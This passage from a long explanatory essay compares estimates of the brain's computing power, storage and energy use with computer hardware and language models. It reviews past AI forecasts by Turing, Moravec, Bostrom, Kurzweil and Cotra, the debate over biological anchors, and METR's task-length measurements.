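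A chip's speed also depends on numerical precision. The V100 reaches 10¹⁴ FLOP/s only when it multiplies matrices of 16-bit numbers. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it reaches about 1.5 × 10¹³. Measurements of synapse size suggest that a synapse's strength needs only about five bits, so a chip designed for less precise numbers could do more useful operations with the same circuits. This could improve brain simulations, although memory and communication usually limit them.

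### Having the wiring diagram isn't enough

Faster hardware wouldn't have made these simulations intelligent. Izhikevich's model produced rhythms like those in real brains, but he didn't report that it could do any task. IBM ran a simulation with 100 trillion connections in 2012 but said it wasn't a realistic brain, according to Popular Science's *Simulated Brain Ramps Up To Include 100 Trillion Synapses* (2012). To match a person, researchers also need to know what to compute, and they may not be able to work that out even from complete data about a system.

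Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard neuroscience methods on the 6502 processor, which engineers understand completely. They had a map of all 3,510 transistors and a simulation in which they could record or disable any of them. They used three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, in place of an animal's behaviours.

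When they disabled transistors one at a time, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that only that game needed while it was starting up. A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might have wrongly concluded that it had a transistor specifically for *Donkey Kong*.

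Five other transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. Neuroscientists often use this kind of relationship to infer what a neuron does, but none of the five had a direct role in setting brightness. Averaging the activity in different parts of the chip also produced brain-like rhythms, which were only a side effect of the chip's operation. So the rhythms in Izhikevich's model are weak evidence that it processed information as a brain does.

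When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed the basic cycle in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

Starting a game uses many parts of a chip at once, which made the test harder. Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. Still, the chip was much easier to study than a brain, because it had only one type of transistor, it had no randomness, and the researchers could record every part of it.

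Although these methods couldn't explain how the chip worked, programmers could use the wiring map to run its software because they already knew how a transistor behaves. Neurons vary much more than transistors. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung suggests that differences in their ion channels may make each neuron respond differently, so a map of their connections may not be enough to simulate them.

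The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows how much an operation count can leave out. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Even if each neuron needed a network as large as the one David Beniaguev and his colleagues trained to imitate a cortical cell, simulating all 302 would take about 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 6% of a V100 GPU's capacity. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does.

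In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded. The signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. In December 2024, Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published a simulation of the worm's nervous system and body that could zigzag towards food. This is progress, but the simulation reproduces only a small part of what a worm does.

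A wiring diagram and very simple neurons can be enough to simulate some behaviours. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a simple model of a fruit fly's brain from a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in starting to feed. At one operation per update, updating every connection 1,000 times a second would take 5 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, about a two-thousandth of a V100's speed.

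In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar gave pairs of artificial networks the same connections but different neuron properties. They found that sharing a wiring diagram often did little to make the networks behave alike. Adding recordings from a small share of one network's neurons could be enough to predict the activity of the rest. If brains behave like these networks, researchers may not need to measure every neuron in detail, but they will need more than a wiring diagram.

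The same year, Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a simulated fly body that could walk and fly. They controlled it with artificial networks trained for the purpose, not with a copy of a fly's brain, so its realistic movement does not show how much computing a real fly's brain does.

### Is the brain a computer?

Some researchers think the problem starts before the conversion, with the idea that neurons send coded messages. In 2019, the neuroscientist Romain Brette argued that this metaphor is misleading. For example, a neuron might fire faster when a line is closer to vertical, but also when it is brighter. A researcher who keeps the brightness constant can work out the line's angle from the firing rate. The rest of the brain can't do this from that neuron alone, because it has no information that the brightness is constant. Brette concludes that a match between spikes and something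 in the world doesn't show that the brain uses the spikes as a code for it. He prefers to think of spikes as events that affect other neurons, the body and, through the body, the world.

Other neurons could settle the ambiguity, since some may respond to brightness but not to angle. In reply to Brette, de-Wit, Ekroll and colleagues (2019) argue in *Is information theory, or the assumptions that surround it, holding back neuroscience?* that the problem is how people use information theory, not the theory itself. They complain that neuroscientists don't think critically enough about who or what receives the information.

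This dispute affects estimates in bits, because the number of bits an experimenter can read from the optic nerve may differ from the number the rest of the brain can use. Similarly, a synapse's 4.7 bits are what someone could learn by measuring it. The dispute matters less for estimates based on simulating neurons, because a program only has to reproduce each spike's effects, regardless of what, if anything, the spike means.

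Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap argued in 2022 that the dispute over whether the brain is a computer is mostly about definitions. In computer science, a computer is any physical system that could in principle carry out any computation, and they say the brain is literally a computer in that sense. In everyday speech, a computer is a manufactured device that processes inputs step by step. A brain isn't such a device, and it doesn't retrieve memories the way a laptop opens files, since people partly reconstruct what they remember. The choice of definition doesn't change the number of operations a machine would need.

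The philosopher Tim van Gelder's objection is about how the brain works, so a definition can't settle it. In 1995, he compared the mind to the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines running at a steady speed. A computer could do this job by repeatedly measuring the engine's speed, comparing it with the target and calculating how far to move a steam valve. Watt's governor instead has two weighted arms on a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the valve, which slows the engine. The governor never calculates anything. Van Gelder suggested that thinking may be more like the governor than the computer, with the brain, body and surroundings continuously affecting one another.

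Even if he is right, a cheap chip can still replace the governor, so his argument doesn't refute an estimate of how much computing would be enough. It does give a reason not to ask how many FLOP/s the governor performs, because the answer could be zero, the few operations per second that the chip needs, or the trillions needed to simulate the metal arms in detail.

The body can also change how much computing a task takes. When a runner lands on uneven ground, her tendons stretch and absorb some of the shock before her brain can react. Carlsmith's estimates cover only the brain's part of such a task. A robot with stiff legs might need extra computing to make the corrections that the runner's tendons make for her, while one with better legs might need less computing than she does.

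## How well have hardware comparisons predicted human-level machines?

To turn an estimate of the brain's speed into a date, forecasters such as Moravec and Kurzweil assumed that computers would keep improving at the same pace:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(brain's speed ÷ today's speed)

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) starts from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching 10¹⁴, an estimate for the human brain, requires a 67-fold increase, or about six doublings. That takes six years if speeds double every 12 months and nine if they double every 18. Because the date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, even a large error in the estimate shifts it fairly little. If the brain needs a thousand times as much computing, the ten extra doublings delay the date by only 10 to 15 years.

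The formula estimates when the hardware will be available. Anyone forecasting a human-level machine must also claim that the software will exist by then or soon after, and forecasters have been much more accurate about hardware than about software.

### Turing's fifty years

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) made an early forecast of this kind, comparing memory instead of speed. In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with 10⁹ bits of storage could play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

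Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the low end and guessed that only a very small fraction served the higher kinds of thinking. He saw no need for faster machines, because their parts already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells. He wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He could write about 1,000 digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years would produce about 10⁹ digits. He hoped for a quicker method, such as writing a simple program that learns as a child does.

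Computers had the memory Turing predicted by 2000. The Manchester computer of 1950 held about 165,000 bits, and an ordinary home computer in 2000 could hold about 10⁹. But no program in 2000 could play the imitation game as well as he had predicted. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which people chatted with a human and a program at the same time. The language model GPT-4.5, instructed to act like a particular kind of person, passed as the human 73% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B passed 56% of the time, also above Turing's threshold.

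Llama's 405 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, occupy 6.5 × 10¹² bits, about 6,500 times the 10⁹ bits Turing allowed. This doesn't prove his figure wrong, because a much smaller program might do as well. His forecast for the imitation game was about 25 years too early, and the method that worked was closer to his idea of teaching a "child machine" than to having sixty programmers write the program by hand.

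### Moravec's thousand-dollar brain

In 1998 Moravec predicted that a computer running at 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the brain, would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He argued that machines' abilities would grow with their computing power, as they had so far. Vision programs could track a white line at 1 MIPS, follow a road at 100, and pick out objects in clutter at 10,000. For decades AI researchers had worked on machines of about 1 MIPS, so their slow progress did not surprise him.

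Moravec recalls that in 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million chips and match the brain in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer to do it in about 20 years, and in the 1980s he predicted that a $10,000 machine would do it by 2020 or 2030. Each time he revised his prediction, he had become less hopeful that anyone would spend much on AI.

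Moravec's 1998 forecast did well on processing speed. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that launched at $999 in 2025, performs about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and more than 10¹⁴ when it multiplies matrices of 16-bit numbers. The match is loose, since Moravec was counting general-purpose instructions and the card only works as part of a computer. His forecast was far off on memory. He thought matching the brain would take 100 terabytes, about 6,000 times the card's 16 gigabytes.

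Robots with human abilities have not yet appeared, though the 2020s aren't over. Moravec also wrongly predicted that AI wouldn't arrive until computers were cheap, because he thought nobody would waste a machine costing tens of millions of dollars on "doing what any human can do". Instead, companies spent billions on large computers. He did expect manufacturers to train software on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer and then copy the results into every robot, which is roughly how companies now produce and distribute language models.

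### Bostrom's two bounds

Bostrom used Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as a lower bound. For the upper bound, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 signals a second and five bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. He expected supercomputers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024.

Both of Bostrom's hardware forecasts came true. He notes in a postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005. Another IBM machine, Summit, passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. He also correctly expected leading AI laboratories to have such hardware within ten years of its arrival.

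His software forecast was a "wild guess" that by 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them. He had some evidence that there might be few principles to find. When researchers rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region learned to process them, which suggests that much of the cortex learns in a similar way.

Neuroscientists had not worked out those principles by 2012. Artificial neural networks took off that year, but their developers trained them with backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. Bostrom had dismissed backpropagation as biologically unrealistic and poor at scaling beyond a few thousand neurons, but developers still use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of parameters.

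Nick Bostrom's "How Long Before Superintelligence?" set out a case for superhuman AI by 2033. In 2008, when computers had already reached his lower estimate of the human brain's processing power, Bostrom put the chance of superhuman AI by that date at less than 50%. It is too early to judge that estimate.

### Kurzweil's missing factor of a hundred

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010 and a $1,000 computer to match it by around 2020. He also predicted that scientists would have good models of the brain by the mid-2020s and that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) gives the same 2020 date for hardware and 2029 as the date by which the software for intelligence would be largely ready.

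Japan's K computer reached 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2011, a year later than Kurzweil predicted for a supercomputer. The cheap computer he predicted is much later, since the $999 graphics card of 2025 ran at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and was still a hundred times too slow. Moravec was right and Kurzweil wrong about almost the same hardware, mainly because Moravec's estimate for the brain was a hundredth of Kurzweil's. Neither had strong evidence for his estimate.

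Kurzweil's 2029 date for the Turing test looks better, and machines have already passed five-minute versions. But in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a much harder version, in which each judge interviews the candidates for two hours. He also expected engineers to learn how to build the software by scanning brains, whereas they built language models by training them on text.

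Kurzweil's best-known date is 2045, for the "singularity", when he expected machine intelligence to transform human life. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend $10¹² a year on computing, so each year would add 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to ten billion brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶. That increase requires 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. Even in the late 1990s, when progress was unusually fast, Moravec saw a doubling only every 12 months.

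### Were the computers fast enough already?

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence and was Moravec's doctoral adviser, thought hardware comparisons missed the point. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". According to Moravec, McCarthy used to joke that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If human-level machines depend on a new idea, trends in computer prices can't predict when someone will have it.

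McCarthy thought chess machines such as Deep Blue relied on heavy computation because their programmers lacked the understanding that a grandmaster has. He expected that with better understanding, programs would play as well using far less computing, as Pocket Fritz later did.

Go supported his view less well. He called the weakness of Go programs "scandalous" and blamed a failure to understand how people divide a position into parts. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, although its developers hadn't first worked out how people do this. They used a great deal of computing to train neural networks on human games and on games the program played against itself.

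Much of AI since then has followed the same pattern. New ideas mattered, including the transformer, the network design behind most language models, but many of the successful ones were ways to make good use of more computing. Nobody has built a human-level program for a 1977 computer or shown that it can't be done. McCarthy may still be right about what is possible, but Moravec's advice to watch the hardware would have been more useful for guessing when machines would improve.

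### From running a mind to training one

A fast computer still needs software. By 2020, developers had a general way to produce software they didn't know how to write, by training a large neural network on a lot of data. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, therefore asked how much computing it would take to train a machine with human abilities, and when someone could afford it. She estimated the total number of FLOPs needed for training, whereas earlier forecasters had estimated the speed a computer would need.

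She wanted a date for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since nobody knew how much training that would take, she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | How it sets the amount of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | All the computing a brain does from birth to about age 32 | 5% |
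| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from examples lasting seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with examples lasting hours to days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with examples lasting weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries | 10% |

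The other 10% covered the chance that none of these would be enough.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. It multiplies Carlsmith's central estimate by about 32 years in seconds:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

For the horizon anchors, training compute is the FLOP needed to run the network for one second, times the length of an example in seconds, times the number of examples. A network that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and needs 10¹³ one-second examples takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If the network has to act for 12 days before its performance can be scored, each example lasts about 10⁶ seconds and training takes 10³⁵ FLOP.

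The evolution anchor multiplies about 10²⁵ FLOP/s for all the animals alive at once by 10¹⁶ seconds to get 10⁴¹ FLOP. More than 90% of this total comes from nematode worms. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the total as 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

Cotra then projected how much companies would spend, how quickly computing would get cheaper, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing required. Her combined estimate was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

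### Past the lifetime anchor

Developers trained a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, equal to one human lifetime at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, within two years of her report. Training a language model takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token of text. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, so its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, or about 20 and 500 human lifetimes.

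These models could write essays, answer exam questions and produce working code far better than any earlier program, but they did not transform the world in Cotra's sense. GPT-4 could do many things that take a person a few minutes, but it usually failed at jobs that take hours. Later models can do some of those jobs, but they needed 500 lifetimes' worth of training rather than one.

The lifetime anchor was too low, at least for the methods developers have used, and Cotra was right to give it little weight. A brain starts with structure shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and the anchor leaves out the computation needed to produce that structure.

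The result is much weaker evidence about Carlsmith's estimate. If the brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of his mechanistic range, a lifetime of computation takes 10²⁶ FLOP. Training GPT-4 took less than that, and training Grok 4 took more. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, a lifetime would take 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times as much as training Grok 4.

### Why 2052 now looks late

Most forecasters now expect human-level AI sooner than Cotra originally did. Astral Codex Ten puts the current range at the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra herself had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022. According to the post, her forecast was off mainly because she misjudged algorithms, and her anchors contributed little to the error.

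Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less training computation in 2019 than in 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers couldn't measure it directly, as they could progress on image tests. She warned that she had spent less time on this than on any other part of the model.

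The post cites a 2025 review in which John Crox checked a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, against Epoch's data. Algorithms were becoming about 3 times as efficient each year, while the forecasts had assumed about 1.3 times. AlexNet's task was old and fairly easy, so researchers had less room to improve on it than on frontier tasks. With hardware and spending included, the effective computing available for training grew 10.7 times a year, rather than 3.6 times.

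In a rough calculation, the growth rate shifts the date by about ten years. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and the post describes the distance to go as 12 orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6 times a year would cover that distance in 22 years, by about 2042, while growth of 10.7 times a year would take 12 years, until about 2032. Davidson's full model gives similar dates, 2043 with his own numbers and 2030 with Epoch's.

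The same arithmetic shows that the brain estimate matters less than its wide range suggests. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s spans four orders of magnitude, but moving from one end to the other shifts the predicted date by only seven years at the slower growth rate and by less than four at the faster one. A forecaster in 2020 would have gained more from studying algorithms than from refining the brain estimate.

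Astral Codex Ten counts the corrected date of 2030 in the model's favour because it "matches the current vibes". Agreement with other forecasts is a weak test, because they could all be wrong.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, thinks this approach is a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that brains and machines use computing in such different ways that forecasters can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. He thinks predicting human-level AI for the year when computers match the brain's FLOPs is no better than predicting it for the year when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, which nobody would do. How much computing a machine needs depends on its design, he argues, and the first design that works will probably be one today's forecasters don't know about.

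He also thought Cotra's dates were too late, because if the known methods would take until the 2050s, people would have thirty years to find better ones and would probably succeed.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the report's purpose. In Karnofsky's view, the report estimated when transformative AI would become affordable using existing methods, without assuming that it would be built that way. The estimate was a rough limit on how late transformative AI could arrive, because better methods would only bring the date forward.

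The dialogue already contains a reply to this answer. If surprises can only make AI come sooner, 2052 should be a late date in the forecast, not the middle. Even as a limit, 2052 may be wrong, because someone could have a brain's worth of hardware, or a trillion times that, and still not know how to turn it into a mind.

In 2026, Scott Alexander judged that Cotra and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computing, and it has been smooth enough to measure, as Cotra expected. No new approach has replaced deep learning. But AI has advanced faster than her model predicted, as Yudkowsky expected.

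*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is too generous. According to the post, if someone multiplies five numbers that are each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of less than five. But this relies on knowing roughly what each number should be, and multiplying or averaging doesn't help when one of them has no connection to the question. The post treats the nematodes as a sign of this problem, since the amount of computing worms did has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build a mind.

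Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one hardly changes the predicted date. The reply to Alexander compares this to an economist's growth forecast that allows for both the Second Coming and an alien visit. Even if the two cancelled out, a prime minister would stop trusting the economist.

The post also disputes the claim that nothing fundamental has changed. Since 2024, developers have made models more capable by letting them reason at length before they answer, which takes extra computing each time someone uses the model. Cotra's forecast covered only the computing used for training. One commenter defends her, arguing that these gains soon run out because long reasoning eventually costs more than hiring a person.

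Yudkowsky was closer on the direction, but he gave few dates that can be checked. His objection is strongest against treating an anchor as the amount of computing that AI will need. It is weaker against Karnofsky's use of the anchors as a limit, which is consistent with events so far.

### From the same brain to a 0.4% chance

Brain estimates have also supported a very sceptical forecast. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 0.4%. They meant AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for no more than people charge. They listed ten things that would have to happen, estimated the probability of each if the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

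0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

The smallest number, 16%, is the chance that running a machine equivalent to one person will cost less than $25 an hour. This step depends on how much computing is needed to match a brain. In 2024 a chip that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s rented for a few dollars an hour. If that is enough to match a person, the price was already below $25. If it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the machine would cost a few hundred dollars an hour, and at 10²¹ it would cost millions. Someone who takes the high estimates seriously can draw on the same literature as Cotra and conclude that AI workers will be unaffordable for decades.

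Most of the scepticism comes from steps that don't depend on the brain estimate. Even if the cost step were certain, the total would rise only to 2.5%, because it is multiplied by nine other probabilities, such as a 60% chance of cheap, capable robots and a 70% chance of avoiding delays from war. This method gives a low answer whenever the list is long, and it is easy to be too pessimistic about later steps. If AI already did most office work cheaply, for example, companies would have far more reason and ability to build robots and chip factories.

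### What forecasters extrapolate now

Many current forecasts use measurements of AI systems instead of brains. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on mostly software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that this length had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered some recent models' values by up to 20%. By May, the best model's task length was at least 16 hours, about the longest the test can measure reliably.

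Forecasters can put task length into the formula Bostrom used for speed. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 160 hours takes 3.3 doublings, or about 10 months at the faster rate and 21 at the slower one. They still have to choose a target length. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI rapidly taking over AI research, guessed that models would begin to seriously speed up their own development once they could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. The post adds that METR's graph doesn't translate perfectly into real work. The target is therefore uncertain, as it was for speed, but researchers can check progress towards it every few months.

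Alexander also uses METR's results to rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, because models that can handle tasks of seconds haven't been transformative. This confuses Cotra's horizon, which is how long a model must act before its performance can be scored in training, with METR's, which is how long a task takes a person. Language models get most of their training by predicting the next token, which is about as short a horizon as possible, and they can now do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this suggests that training on short examples achieves more than Cotra expected.

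Other forecasts centre on how much AI speeds up AI research. If AI doubles the pace of research, a year's progress in algorithms takes six months, and the resulting models may speed up research again. Davidson added this feedback to Cotra's model in 2023, which moved the middle of her forecast from 2053 to 2043. His version still needs an estimate of how much training human-level AI takes. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures, praised Cotra's model but replaced her anchors with his own estimates of the computing required.

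Brain estimates still help in judging how far algorithms could improve. If a brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a 32-year-old has learned everything they know with about 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4. That suggests training could be much more efficient, although a learner that starts without the brain's inherited structure might never reach the brain's efficiency. If the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the gap shrinks to a factor of five.

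## How do today's AI systems compare with a person on these measures?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how many parameters their best models have, so a comparison with a person needs a model whose weights anyone can download. One is Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral AI released on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral's own documentation ranks some open Chinese models above it, and about a week after its release, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of a newer Chinese one.

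### Operations and storage

Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 52 billion of them for each token, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Most of the parameters belong to 128 subnetworks called experts. At each step the model picks four experts to run, along with one that always runs. Each active parameter takes about two FLOPs per token, a multiplication and an addition:

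2 × 52 billion ≈ 10¹¹ FLOP per token

At 100 tokens per second, that comes to 10¹³ FLOP/s. The real speed may be lower. *Mistral Large 3*, a reference page on rgb.ir, lists 60 tokens per second, which would mean about 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That speed is apparently for Large 4, since the test score beside it is Large 4's. Neither FLOP/s figure includes the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

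Large 4 could memorise 3.8 × 10¹² bits, or about 470 gigabytes, at the 3.6 bits per parameter that John Morris and colleagues measured. Their largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, about 1/700 as many, so this is an extrapolation. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's figure of two bits per parameter gives 260 gigabytes. They also tested a network with 32 experts, and an ordinary network of the same size stored only about 1.3 times as much, so the use of experts probably doesn't change these estimates much.

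### Words of experience

In *Hostages*, an essay on the future of mathematics, Mordecki (2026) estimates that a person encounters 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood. The essay gives no source for this range. Someone who hears or reads 15,000 words a day encounters about 10⁸ by age 18. Reaching 10⁹ by that age would take 150,000 words a day, or nearly 16 hours of listening at an audiobook narrator's pace, which few people can do.

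Mistral AI does not list how many tokens Large 4 was trained on. The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* reports that Kimi K2, a 2025 model with about as many parameters, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That is roughly 12 trillion words, at least 12,000 times as many as a person encounters. Reading them at 238 words a minute for 16 hours a day would take about 140,000 years.

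The difference arises partly because a model learns about far more subjects than any one person. Mistral intends Large 4 to handle more than 160 languages, for example. Learning grammar seems to take much less text. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to training on 100 million words or fewer, about what a child encounters. Its organisers reported that the winning models did better on the competition's language tests than models trained on trillions of words. Those tests covered little of the factual knowledge that people want from a large model.

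A person also learns from much more than words. At 10⁷ bits per second, a low estimate for one eye, a person takes in about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits over 18 years of waking life. Kimi K2's training text, at four bytes per token, comes to about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or one-eighth as much. But the visual total includes time spent looking at unchanging scenes, so these figures can't establish whether the person had more to learn from than the model.

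### Power

The usual figure of 20 watts covers only the brain. The whole body, which the brain depends on, uses about 100 watts at rest.

All the examples in Large 4's documentation run on eight graphics processors, according to news.at. Sharma estimates that Nvidia's B200 processor uses about 1,000 watts and that cooling and other overheads multiply a data centre's electricity use by 1.2 to 1.5. Eight B200s would therefore use about 10,000 watts including overheads, as much as 500 brains.

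But one server can handle many conversations at once. To write a single token, the processors have to fetch all 52 billion active parameters from memory, which is 52 gigabytes at one byte each. At 100 tokens per second, one conversation uses about 8% of the rate at which eight B200s can read their memory, but only about 0.03% of their arithmetic capacity. Operators therefore process conversations together, so that the chips can fetch a parameter once and use it for several conversations. If 500 conversations shared the server, for example, each would account for 20 watts, the same as a brain. The real number depends on the operator and the length of the conversations.

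These figures leave out training. If Large 4 trained on as many tokens as Kimi K2, its training took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At Sharma's working figure of 10¹² FLOP per joule, that is about 1,300 megawatt-hours. A brain uses 5.6 megawatt-hours in 32 years for learning and everything else it does. But millions of people can use the same trained model, while each person has to learn from the beginning.

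Sharma also estimates that the brain does about 30 to 3,000 times as much computing per joule as AI hardware, assuming that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and uses 20 watts. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, the brain would do half as much computing per joule as Sharma assumes for the chips.

### The model beside a person

| Measure | Person | Mistral Large 4 | What the figures include |
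|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ synapses | 1.05 × 10¹² parameters | All connections, though the model uses only 5% for each token |
| Possible storage | 25–590 terabytes | 260–470 gigabytes | Distinguishable synapse sizes; an extrapolation from small models |
| Memory shown in tests | About 10⁹ bits, or 0.125 gigabytes | Not measured | What people retained from text, pictures and sounds |
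| Computation | 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 6 × 10¹² to 10¹³ FLOP/s | Enough to match a whole brain; one conversation |
| Output | About 10 bits per second | 240–400 bits per second | English text at one bit per character and four characters per token |
| Words of experience | 10⁸–10⁹ | About 10¹³ | Language only; the model's figure is Kimi K2's |
| Power in use | 20 watts | About 10,000 watts | A brain without its body; a server that many people share |
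| Energy used while learning | 5.6 megawatt-hours | About 1,300 megawatt-hours | 32 years of brain activity; training with Kimi K2's number of tokens |

The model's storage is 50 to 2,000 times smaller than the brain's capacity, but 2,000 to 4,000 times larger than the amount Landauer found people remember. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the model's figure assumes a network trained only to memorise, and nobody has trained a person that way.

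Counting connections also exaggerates how much smaller the model is than the brain. The model has 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. But at 100 tokens per second, its active parameters do about 5 × 10¹² multiplications per second, while the brain's synapses receive between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes per second. If each spike counts as one operation, the model does only 2 to 200 times fewer operations per second than the brain. This gap is narrower because a synapse is idle most of the time.

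A machine may also need a memory much larger than the information it holds. In the discussion of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, one commenter argues that the brain probably holds far less than 10¹⁴ bytes of information, but that a machine doing the same job might still need a circuit that large. The commenter adds that circuits that run quickly and cheaply never pack information as tightly as possible. Large 4 fits this pattern because it keeps a trillion parameters in memory so that it can use a small, suitable selection at each step.

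In the computation row, the person's figure covers everything a brain does, including balance, vision and breathing, while the model's covers only writing text. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* reports that Large 4, on its "high" setting, takes an average of 15 minutes per task in the Intelligence Index, a collection of tests. If the model writes 60 tokens per second the whole time, a task takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform that many operations in six seconds, but few people could do a demanding coding or science task that quickly. Most of the brain's computation must either go to other things or do the task in a way that needs more operations.

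### Ability rose while the brain estimates stayed the same

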